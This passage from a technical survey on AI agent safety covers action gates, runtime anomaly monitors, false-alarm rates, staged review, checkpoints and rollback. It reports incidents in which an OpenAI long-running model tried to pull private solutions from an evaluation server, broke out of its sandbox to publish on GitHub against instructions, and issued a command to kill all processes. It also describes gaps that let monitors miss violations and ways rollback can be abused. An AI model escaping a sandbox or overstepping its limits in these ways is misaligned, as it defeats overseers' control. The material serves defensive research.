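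The fifth kind of damage reversed the gate's judgment, so it blocked actions it should have admitted and vice versa. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but it completed only 13.7% of the work. Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety but only 4.7 on completion. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks nearly everything and looks safe for the same reason as the broken reviewer in Jing and colleagues' tests. Reports of a gate's safety score should therefore include the completion rate.

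The group also replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a copy of the environment. Gemini's safety adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion rose slightly to 89.7. Safety adherence fell marginally for Qwen and GLM. Apparently, the quality of the predictions had been limiting Gemini, but something else was limiting the other two models.

Violations remained for all three models, even though the feedback on each tested action came from running it. Testing an action in the copy shows what it does from one state, under whatever checks are available, but not whether the agent should have been reading certain records ten steps earlier. In one of the recorded runs with an advisory world model, an agent wrote a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The world model detected no private data in the text and no unauthorised tool calls, and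 output a risk of zero. The agent filed the report successfully, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. Detecting that violation requires a record of what the agent had opened, because nothing in the report's text would have revealed it.

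## Anomaly monitoring: detecting trouble while the agent runs

The agent that filed the compliance report had earlier broken a rule about access to neighbouring cases, but nothing in the report showed it. An anomaly monitor records the whole run and checks the record for broken rules or unusual behaviour, so it can connect the filing with what the agent read earlier. Its findings depend on what the record contains, and their usefulness depends on how many false alarms come with them and how fast someone acts on a true one.

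### What the record contains

A log of tool calls, with their arguments and results, is the easiest record to keep. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) collects it at a gateway between the agent and its tools, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. For the office task, the log would show that the agent listed a folder, deleted seven files and sent one message to Dana.

A log of the agent's commands would not show everything the computer did. When an agent prints a file with the standard Linux program `cat`, the log contains a single command. If someone has replaced `cat` with a doctored copy that also opens a connection to an outside computer, the log looks the same. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 16 probes into the operating system. The probes record when programs start, stop or try to stop each other, which files they open, rename or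 remove, and which network addresses they contact. They also log address lookups, so a reviewer sees a domain name instead of a string of numbers.

System events can also help explain a vague tool call. An agent that operates a desktop may send only "click at these coordinates", which doesn't show why it is clicking. If the probes then record that a browser started, the click is consistent with a request to open a web page.

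Such recording causes little slowdown. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.2 to 3.5% for a tracker of programs and files that runs in the Linux kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports less than 3% for a tool that also reads the encrypted traffic between the agent and its model. This tool uses both records to match what the model wrote with what the machine then did.

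The model's written reasoning is also useful because it may explain why the agent opened a file. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, log this reasoning with the agent's actions and the data the agent exchanges with outside resources. They warn that a compromised agent may write misleading reasoning, so a monitor shouldn't assume it's true. They keep the log in a separate environment where agents can add entries but can't read or change old ones.

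### What isolation hides

A strong sandbox can hide much of an agent's activity from monitoring tools. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks programs and files on their computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork's code in a virtual machine, this software could no longer monitor what the code was doing, because the whole virtual machine appears on the host as one opaque process.

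As of May 2026, Anthropic's answer was to let administrators fetch event logs afterwards, which it concedes isn't the same as live monitoring. Investigators can use the logs to work out what happened, but not to stop an upload that has already finished. Probes inside the virtual machine could restore visibility, but they would run in the same environment as the code they monitor.

An attack can be hard to spot even in a complete log. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call, and it concludes that no signal remains to find afterwards. That is true of the single entry, but earlier entries may still show that the agent had just read a stranger's document and then opened files its task didn't need.

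### Why the whole sequence matters

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and surrounding software on the same 328 workplace tasks. Each task contained one planted risk, such as hostile text in an uploaded file or a web page. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 triggered a predefined unsafe signal, and 4,344 of those still completed the authorised task. Someone who checked only for task completion would have accepted 97% of the unsafe runs.

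The 68% rate of unsafe runs is a poor guide to ordinary office work, because every task contained a planted risk and the researchers added no defences. The location of the evidence is more useful for monitoring. Zhou and colleagues sorted the evidence into seven stages, from taking in the input to delivering the result. They found it at two or more stages in 97.7% of unsafe runs, and at three or more in 87%. In 818 unsafe runs the delivered result contained no evidence, and the agent completed the task in 810 of these.

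This doesn't prove that a check on single actions would have failed, since one piece of evidence may be enough. The sorting also followed automatic rules that no human checked blind. But a monitor that covers the whole run has several chances to detect trouble, and it can combine signs that are too weak on their own.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Asked to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it then tried to recover them from the server that evaluated submissions. OpenAI paused access to the model. The company's controls had judged actions one at a time, and it found that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the sequence as a whole.

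Before restoring access, OpenAI retrained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the model's actions as they happen, looking across the whole sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

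OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and the replayed model didn't always attempt the same thing again. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so its low severity rating seems partly due to luck.

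### Three ways to decide what is abnormal

A fixed rule defines in advance what counts as trouble. It can cover one event, such as a deletion in the payroll folder, or a sequence, such as opening payroll data and later sending a message to an outside address. A budget is a rule that limits a quantity. For instance, Hu and colleagues stopped their test agents after 30 rounds so that none could run forever. Rules take very little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss any trouble that the people who wrote them didn't think of.

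A baseline is learned from past runs, and the monitor flags departures from it. Suppose an office agent sends 20 emails on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. On a day with *x* emails, the departure is

*z* = (*x* − 20) / 5.

A runaway mailing of 60 emails gives *z* = 8, far outside the usual range. Emailing Dana her colleagues' salaries once barely changes *z*, because the number of emails is normal and only the content is wrong.

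TraceAegis learns from the logs of normal runs which tools follow which. If two tools appear in both orders, it accepts either order. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each short sequence of tools makes sense. In a simulated clinic, for example, knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics. The monitor flags a run that picks a department before analysing the symptoms. It also flags a run that follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

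Liu and colleagues built a dataset with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Using the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The reported precision and accuracy imply that half the test runs were abnormal and that TraceAegis raised false alarms on about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. In a technology company's own attack exercise, it caught 132 of 140 runs in which the testers disturbed the sequence.

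All of these agents follow a short, fixed workflow. But an office assistant may tidy a folder on Monday and plan a conference on Tuesday, so a new sequence of tool calls often reflects only a new request. TraceAegis also never removes a learned relation between tools from its baseline. If the logs it learns from include an attack, the attack's sequence presumably counts as normal from then on.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples can wrongly flag a lot of harmless activity. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one trained on 35,000 synthetic runs that raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data.

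A language model can monitor the sequence without a list of bad actions or a history of good ones because it assesses whether the actions fit the task. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a model to check an agent's run at intervals for faults such as endless loops and redundant steps. Checking one action at a time can't reveal these faults because each repetition looks fine. Monitoring with a language model uses more tokens and time as the record gets longer, and its errors are harder to predict than those of a written rule.

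### AgentSentinel's results

When a program started by the agent attempts a sensitive operation, AgentSentinel suspends the program. Rules decide the clear cases, and a language model judges the others from a summary of the task and the chain of events that led to the operation. AgentSentinel then resumes or ends the program, so it can block sensitive operations as well as detect them.

Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios with four models from 2024 and early 2025. Without a defence, 87% of the attacks succeeded on average. AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6% of scenarios, wrongly blocked harmless operations in 10.8%, and let a malicious one through in 4.2%. In the rest, the task or the attack failed anyway. The rate of successful defence varied by model, from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

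The comparison with a version that lacked the system probes is more likely to still hold than these rates. In that version, the model judged tool calls from the conversation alone. The average success rate fell to 29.2%, and malicious operations got through in 56.2% of scenarios. Many of the attacks happen inside a program that the agent started for an ordinary reason, so a log of tool calls doesn't show them.

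Most false alarms came from software installation, which needs administrator rights. In one case, an agent had to extract text from a PDF. AgentSentinel, with GPT-4o as the judge, blocked the agent from installing a standard PDF tool and then from building the tool from source, and the agent gave up.

In tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent made 525 tool calls, which produced 4,990 events that needed a decision. Rules settled 56% of these, stored earlier verdicts settled 14%, and the model had to judge the remaining 30%, or almost three events per tool call. AgentSentinel allows each program 110 seconds for checks, after which it stops suspending the program and only logs what it does. This lets slow tasks continue, but a program that performs many sensitive operations may be the one that most needs to be stopped.

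### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Every scenario in that test contained an attack, whereas in daily use nearly every action is harmless. Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. On an average day it produces

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

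In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which here is about 0.9%. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours a day to find slightly less than one harmful action. Reviewers in that position would probably start dismissing alarms unread, as the users of permission prompts did.

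Raising recall to 100% would hardly change this, since it would add one true alarm every ten days and leave the hundred false ones a day. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000. None of the detectors described here comes near that rate in its published tests, although most count false alarms per run or per scenario, which is more lenient when a run contains many actions.

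In practice, alarms may be easier to handle than you would expect from their total number, because they cluster. If a weekly backup triggers thirty alarms, a reviewer can dismiss them all at once. Harmful actions also cluster, so a monitor that misses the first deletion in a series may catch the fifth.

### Staged review

Most of the alarms don't need human review. In a staged review, a check that takes little time or compute covers everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that takes more. Suppose a language model reviews the 101 daily alarms along with the actions that preceded them, and it confirms 90% of the truly harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. A person then sees about five false alarms and 0.81 true ones a day.

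The model reads about 101 cases instead of 10,000, and the person reads about six instead of 101. But recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second check misses some of the harmful actions that the first flagged and can't recover any that the first missed. Auto mode's two stages involve the same trade-off. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic if both flag the same harmless deletions.

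Zhang and colleagues measured a version of this in October 2026. Rules select which pending actions a model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) examines. During tuning, the same model rewrites both the rules and the examiner's instructions after looking at failures on practice data. It keeps a revision only if this score improves:

*J* = recall − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost).

The test used recorded runs of older agents on workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe and 68 safe.

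| Setup | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules select | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules select | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than a check of every action and raised half as many false alarms, but it caught fewer of the unsafe runs. The full check caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, and the log recorded them by element number, so no rule could be based on what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model examined the right actions but judged them too leniently.

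The error rates in the table are less certain than they appear. The system flagged four of 68 safe runs (5.9%), but it flagged 24.2% of safe runs on a separate validation set. Of its 59 correct detections, 14 counted only because Anthropic's safety filters refused to process the record and the researchers treated each refusal as an alarm. In one case, the refusal depended on the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Without the refusals, the catch rate could be as low as 55.6%.

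The test set was also more than half unsafe, so 94% of the alarms were true. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce on average about 59 false alarms and 0.73 true ones, so only 1.2% of alarms would be true. The score *J* gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false-alarm rate, however many runs are harmless. An operator would need to weight the two by how common each error is and how much harm it does.

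A fixed alarm threshold produces more false alarms as runs get longer. Zhang and colleagues' system flags a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Suppose each harmless action independently has a 2% chance of looking suspicious. The chance of at least three such verdicts is about 0.1% over 10 checked actions and about 76% over 200. A threshold that suits short tasks would therefore stop most long ones, so a model that works for days needs a rule that accounts for the run's length.

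### Is the alarm faster than the harm?

An alarm prevents an effect only if detection and response finish before the effect becomes permanent. How long that takes varies, even among the actions of one agent. If the agent starts deleting 212 invoices at one per second and the monitor stops it after 30 seconds, 182 invoices survive. An email to Dana leaves within a second or so, and after that the speed of the alarm hardly matters.

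In one real case, OpenAI's long-running model had improved a method for training small language models and was under instructions to post the results only to the company's Slack. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its submission there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it. One of the six came from another company's AI model and includes a further version of one of the ideas.

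 The hour spent looking for a way out was the time when a monitor could still have helped.

Holding an action until the verdict arrives, as AgentSentinel does, prevents it from taking effect before the review finishes, but the agent has to wait. Holding every action for a slow model would make many tasks impractical. It is sensible to hold actions whose effects quickly become permanent, such as emails, payments and publications, and to review those that are slower or can be undone while the agent continues.

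People can add much more to the delay than the machine does. OpenAI, for example, noticed the agents' message weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face but did not act on it. Similarly, an alarm raised on Friday evening may get no response until someone reads it on Monday, unless software can respond by itself.

### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response is to pause the agent, as OpenAI's monitor does. A false alarm then only delays the task until someone looks. With a hundred false alarms for each true one, a monitor that ended the task at every alarm would ruin a hundred harmless tasks a day. Pausing stops new tool calls, but a program the agent has already started may keep running unless the software suspends it too.

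Revoking credentials cuts off the agent's access to outside services. Cowork's separate session token makes this fairly easy. Revocation is a good response to suspected data theft, but it can't retrieve data that has already left.

Isolation matters most where agents pass work to each other. Zhang and colleagues simulate a team of agents that handles security alerts. A phishing email causes the agent that sorts the alerts to pass on a false claim that the sender is trusted, and a second agent prepares to add the sender to the list of approved addresses. The monitor traces this change to the email, blocks the change and isolates the second agent before any quarantined mail is released. Blocking the change alone would have left the second agent running and still relying on the false claim.

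Sometimes telling the agent what was wrong is enough. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to find and delete all folders with a certain name in a single command. AgentSentinel blocked the command because links inside the folders might point to critical parts of the system. The agent then listed the folders and deleted them one at a time.

When AgentSentinel stops a program partway through its work, it doesn't undo what the program has already done. If the monitor stops the invoice deletion after 30 files, those 30 are gone and the folder is left in a state that nobody planned. An alarm can also trigger a rollback. The monitor's log records the time of the first bad action and the names of the files, but restoring the files requires a copy saved before the deletion began.

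## Rollback: restoring what the agent changed

The saved copy needed to restore those 30 invoices is called a checkpoint. Patil and colleagues argued early for rollback in GoEX, a 2024 design for running actions that language models propose. They argued that people find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result, so the software should let them undo it.

Most research since then has been on other topics. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 with any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. Many of the searches targeted rollback and related topics, so the low number is unlikely to be the result of a careless search. The 27 also cover three different things: reverting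 a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the number for outside effects alone is almost certainly lower. Their survey dates from June 2026, and some of the measurements below are newer.

### What a checkpoint contains

The simplest checkpoint is a full copy of the folder, but making it takes the time needed to copy every file, even if the agent then changes only one word. A copy-on-write snapshot avoids this. The file system stores data in blocks, and the snapshot saves only a list of where the current blocks are. When the agent changes a block, the file system writes the new version somewhere else, so the saved list still points to the old data. If the agent changes 5 MB in a 10 GB folder, the snapshot takes up roughly 5 MB. To roll back, the file system returns to the saved list.

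A program can preview a deletion inside a database transaction and roll it back at any point before committing. It can't roll back a committed transaction, so a tool that commits before returning its result gives the agent no chance to reconsider. The operator could keep the transaction open while someone checks the changes, but an open transaction can block other users.

Running programs also keep data in memory. Suppose the agent has started a server that loaded a damaged customer list. Restoring the list on disk doesn't change the server's copy, and the server may later write the damaged version back. CRIU, a Linux tool, saves a running process so that it can resume from that point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DeltaBox, which extends this kind of tool to agent sandboxes and restores files and processes together. A restored process may still try to use a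 network connection that the computer at the other end has since closed.

The agent's context is the easy part, since the software only has to shorten it.

### A checkpoint before every command

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each command as a transaction. Read-only commands run immediately, and a blacklist blocks known destructive ones. Before any other command, the software copies the workspace. It restores the copy if the command ends with an error and deletes it if the command succeeds.

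In the tests, the sandbox rolled back all 20 commands that failed and left the workspace damaged. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds on average with the sandbox and 4.69 seconds without it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction, but the 1.82-second difference is about 39% of 4.69 seconds. An overhead of 14.5% would imply a baseline of about 12.6 seconds.

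The 1.8 seconds is therefore the more useful number, but it applies to a workspace of about 250 MB. The prototype copies every file, even though the underlying disk system supports much faster snapshots. The test consisted of ten scenarios with a model of about 26 million parameters, far smaller than the models people use as agents.

A more serious limit is that the sandbox rolls back only when a command returns an error. A command that deletes the wrong invoices returns no error, so the sandbox commits the deletion and discards the only copy. To protect against this kind of mistake, an operator has to keep checkpoints long enough for someone to notice it. If an alarm sounds on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the checkpoint has to last until at least Monday.

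### Restoring files and context together

AgentRewind, the system that Zhuang and colleagues built, lets the agent itself decide to go back. At step *t* it saves the pair

*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ),

where *c* is the context and *s* the state of the workspace. The software saves the workspace after every model reply and every tool call, in a private Git repository outside the folder. Two extra tools let the agent list earlier checkpoints and return to one of them with a note about what went wrong.

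To rewind, the software compares the current files with those saved at the checkpoint. It deletes files the agent has created since, reverses edits and restores deleted files. It then starts a new process and rebuilds the earlier context from a log. It doesn't rerun commands from before the checkpoint or ask the model to generate its earlier replies again, so emails the agent sent before the checkpoint don't go out twice.

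The rewind does not undo the effects of calls to outside services. It also cannot restore files that hold secrets, empty folders or most permission settings, because the snapshots leave them out. If the workspace is itself a Git repository, the commits the agent made in it also remain.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks that they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements, and after a failed submission the agent learns only the first one it hasn't met. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

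| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Agent continues, and a small safety model checks every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Agent starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Agent can rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

They also tested AgentRewind with GPT-5.4, removing one part at a time. Completion fell to 65.9% when the software restored the files but not the context, to 51.2% when the agent kept no notes, and to 43.9% when the software restored the context but not the files. The last two figures are below the 62.2% for an agent that can't rewind. An agent that knows about its bad changes can try to fix them, but if the software restores only the context, the agent no longer knows that those changes are still in its files.

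One task shows AgentRewind's advantage over starting again. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair software for astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It chose a wrong setting, and a program overwrote the six files with valid images. When the agent continued from there, it made new broken files whose contents differed from the originals. When it started again, it got the originals back but lost the finished repairs, and all 26 such attempts failed. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

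The benchmark suits this method well, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, the ability to rewind raised completion only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In another test, on 50 runs that had already got stuck, rewinding rescued 30%, compared with 8% for continuing. In all these tests, a checking program told the agent that its work was wrong. Users don't usually supply such a program for everyday tasks like tidying a folder.

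### How far back to go, and what to remember

Zhai and colleagues prove a simple rule for a user who changes the request midway through a task. Find the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new request, at step *i*, and go back to step

*k* = *i* − 1.

Rolling back only to a point after *i*, the step that caused the failure, leaves the conflict in place. Going back further than *i* discards good work and may require more repairs. In simulated tasks, rolling back to *i* gave results about as good as a full restart and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Finding *i* is the hard part, because people may not notice the failure until long after that step.

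*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose which checkpoint to restore. The model first picks a part of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure, then compares the checkpoints in that part to find the latest one where the cause is absent. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewing model decides whether to do it. The reviewing model also checks the run at intervals in case the agent hasn't detected a problem.

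The Rollback-Induced Reflection method also addresses what the agent remembers after a rollback. Suppose an agent moves the 2019 invoices to an archive, discovers that the archive rejects files over 10 MB, and then rolls back the move. The agent should remember the size limit, which still applies, but not that the invoices are in the archive. If it still believes they are there, it may delete the restored invoices as duplicates.

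The memory is therefore stored outside the checkpoint. It contains the goal, general knowledge about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the current state, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint. A milestone such as "the agent moved the invoices in attempt 1" can stay because it describes a past attempt.

Yu and colleagues tested this on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. The full method succeeded in 76.75% of tasks, compared with 70.48% when the agent kept the memory but restored nothing, 69.37% when it restored without the memory, and 67.89% with no recovery method. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times as often as the new one and succeeded in only 53.51% of tasks, so at least with this model, badly chosen rollbacks were worse than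 none.

These experiments measure finished tasks in environments that the software controls completely, whereas an office agent shares its files with other people and uses accounts that belong to other companies.

### When exact restoration is possible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
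- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If last night's backup contains the seven drafts but only the IT department can open it, it meets the first requirement but not the second. If the agent publishes a page with customers' names and then restores the old page, the first two requirements are met, but readers may already have the names.

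Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4. They applied these classes to 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside | Act | 333 |
| R1 | Restorable under the three requirements | Act, then notify | 31 |
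| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved earlier | 18 |
| R3 | Hard to recover; needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

Zhai and colleagues have four classes of action, which roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. They call the first "idempotent", but it covers only actions that change nothing. The word usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of some actions that do change something, such as switching a setting off. R3 has no equivalent in their scheme. It includes changes to access rights, which an agent may be able to make but not reverse.

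A tool's class can depend on the details of the call. The software applies the class of the call's worst effect and treats unknown calls as R4. An operator can lower a private file edit to R1 by arranging a backup, but the software must confirm the backup before the edit runs. If the backup fails, the edit keeps its original class.

The 115 irreversible tools make up 21.5% of the registry and more than half of the tools that change anything. However, all the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, and these shares don't measure how often agents use the tools.

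The review of these labels wasn't independent either. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 tools, and for 139 of them he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. He looked at all 31 tools in R1 and left only one there. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. For example, moving a meeting in a shared calendar may notify the guests. The published rules don't count such notifications, while a strict reviewer would say that outsiders have now seen the change. Letting agents use the R1 tools freely based on the draft label would be unwise.

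### Tools' own annotations

MCP lets tool providers attach hints, such as whether a tool only reads, can destroy data or interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and compared them with the draft labels for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The two disagreed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The class from the hints was more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33.

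One cause of the disagreement is that no combination of hints means "compensable", so the hints could not match the labels for any of the 13 comparable tools in R2. In practice, the boundary between R1 and R2 matters most because that is where the software starts asking for approval. If it followed the hints, 20 tools would run without the approval that the draft labels require, and 41 would need approval that the labels don't require. Ten of the 20 have a read-only hint and an R4 label. Because the labels are drafts, these are disagreements rather than errors, but an operator should check each of these tools before trusting its hint.

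### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how often a gate based on the classes would interrupt an agent. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and the rest from a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The runs included 949 with an injection and 1,209 with no attack.

Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate also rates any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an allowlist. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The gate would have stopped all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have stopped 18. The simpler rule would have required approval 1,895 times in the harmless runs, compared with 1,904 for the gate.

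The gate stops eleven more attacks with nine more questions, but all eleven depend on the decision to treat fetching a web page as a way for data to leak out. If fetching a page counts as ordinary reading, the gate also stops only 18 attacks. The decision is reasonable, since a web address can carry stolen data, but the result shows little about the classes themselves.

The number of questions is a bigger problem. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, 651 (85%) would have included at least one question, which is a lot given how quickly people stop reading approval prompts. Backups hardly reduced the number of questions. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a private backup, and only one of those was in a harmless run. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

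### When a colleague has edited the file since

Restoring the earlier state exactly can be a mistake, because it also undoes changes other people have made since. Suppose the agent changes the sales figure in a shared report from 4% to 40%. An hour later, a colleague moves the review date in the same report from May to June. When someone notices the wrong figure, the software restores the whole file from the copy made before the agent's edit. This corrects the figure but also moves the review back to May without the colleague knowing.

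A three-way merge compares the file as the agent left it with both the version before the agent's edit and the current version.

| Part | Before the agent | Left by the agent | Now | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | up 4% | up 40% | up 40% | up 4% |
| Review | in May | in May | in June | in June |

In the first row, only the "before" version differs from what the agent left, so the merge replaces the agent's edit with the old text. In the second row, only the current version differs, so the merge keeps the colleague's change. If the colleague had also changed the sales figure, say to 5%, both versions would differ from the agent's, and a person would have to choose.

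Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. The merge removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's whenever they were in separate paragraphs, and it left the file alone when both had changed the same line. A more cautious rule restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. It never lost later work, but it couldn't undo the agent's edit once a colleague had changed the file. The edits came one after another, so the tests don't cover a colleague saving the file during a rollback.

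A merge combines text without checking its meaning. If the colleague had added a paragraph proposing two new hires because sales were up 40%, the merge would correct the figure but keep the proposal that relied on it.

The same problem arose with SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compares those two states would count this as a perfect recovery.

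An undo command can protect later work by restoring the old value only if the agent's value is still in place. If the agent changed a price from 10 to 12, the command sets it back to 10 only if it is still 12. In the tests, this restored values nobody had changed since the agent's edit and left later changes alone.

### Undo commands with hidden conditions

Waghmare and Sufi ran six real Git and SQLite tools through 16 situations, each with two sample texts. The documented command completely undid an ordinary Git commit. When the agent had committed during a merge, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, undoing "the last commit" removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. The commit tool's draft label, R1, is therefore correct only in some situations.

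Rollback in SQLite had smaller gaps. Deleting a new table restored the database exactly, unless the table numbered its rows automatically, in which case an empty internal table remained. Another tool committed each change before returning its result, so a later command to cancel the transaction could not undo the change.

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends even more on circumstances. The researchers typed drafts into several kinds of form, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. If the page saved the draft on the computer after every keystroke, Chromium, Firefox and Safari all restored it in full. If the page saved nothing, reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text in an editor with formatting. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser alone may not explain the difference.

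The draft registry classifies closing a tab as R3 on every page. One label can't be right for every page, because some forms save each keystroke and others save nothing. An operator who wants an agent to close tabs freely would have to test the pages it uses.

### Doing it twice

A rollback can also cause new harm outside the restored system. An agent restored to a point before a payment may pay the same invoice again, just as an agent with a shortened context may send the same email twice.

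Ordinary programs usually prevent duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each payment request and reusing it if they have to repeat the request, so the bank recognises the duplicate. After a restore, a language model writes its request again and may produce a new key or a slightly different description, which the bank then treats as a second, legitimate order. An attacker who could make the agent crash just after a payment might use this to get paid twice.

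ACRFence, a 2026 proposal against what its title calls "semantic rollback attacks", addresses this. As Waghmare and Sufi describe it, the system records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what the agent can retry after a restore. AgentRewind's log prevents the agent from repeating only those actions it took before the checkpoint. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, it depends on its own note to avoid paying again, and the note may not mention the payment.

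A rollback can also make a used approval look unused. Suppose the user approves one payment, the agent makes it, and the software then rewinds to the moment after the approval. The agent could then use the same approval to make a second payment. To prevent this, the software should record used approvals and completed payments where a rollback can't change them. It can then refuse the second payment, although it still can't reverse the first.

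## Holding back and compensating outside effects

When a payment cannot be rolled back, a refund can compensate for it. Software can also hold back an outside action until the rest of the task has succeeded, so there is nothing to compensate for if the rest fails. Database researchers described compensation in the 1980s, and recent agent runtimes combine it with holding actions back.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with database jobs that run for a long time. Such a job holds on to the records it uses until it ends, and shorter jobs have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, which they called a saga. Each one commits as soon as it finishes, and other jobs can run in between. Every step *T*ᵢ also has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If the third step fails, the database runs

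*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The guarantee is that either all the steps complete or compensating steps amend the partial job.

If *T*₁ reserves an airline seat, *C*₁ cancels the reservation. This leaves other customers' later bookings in place, but it doesn't return the database to its exact state before *T*₁.

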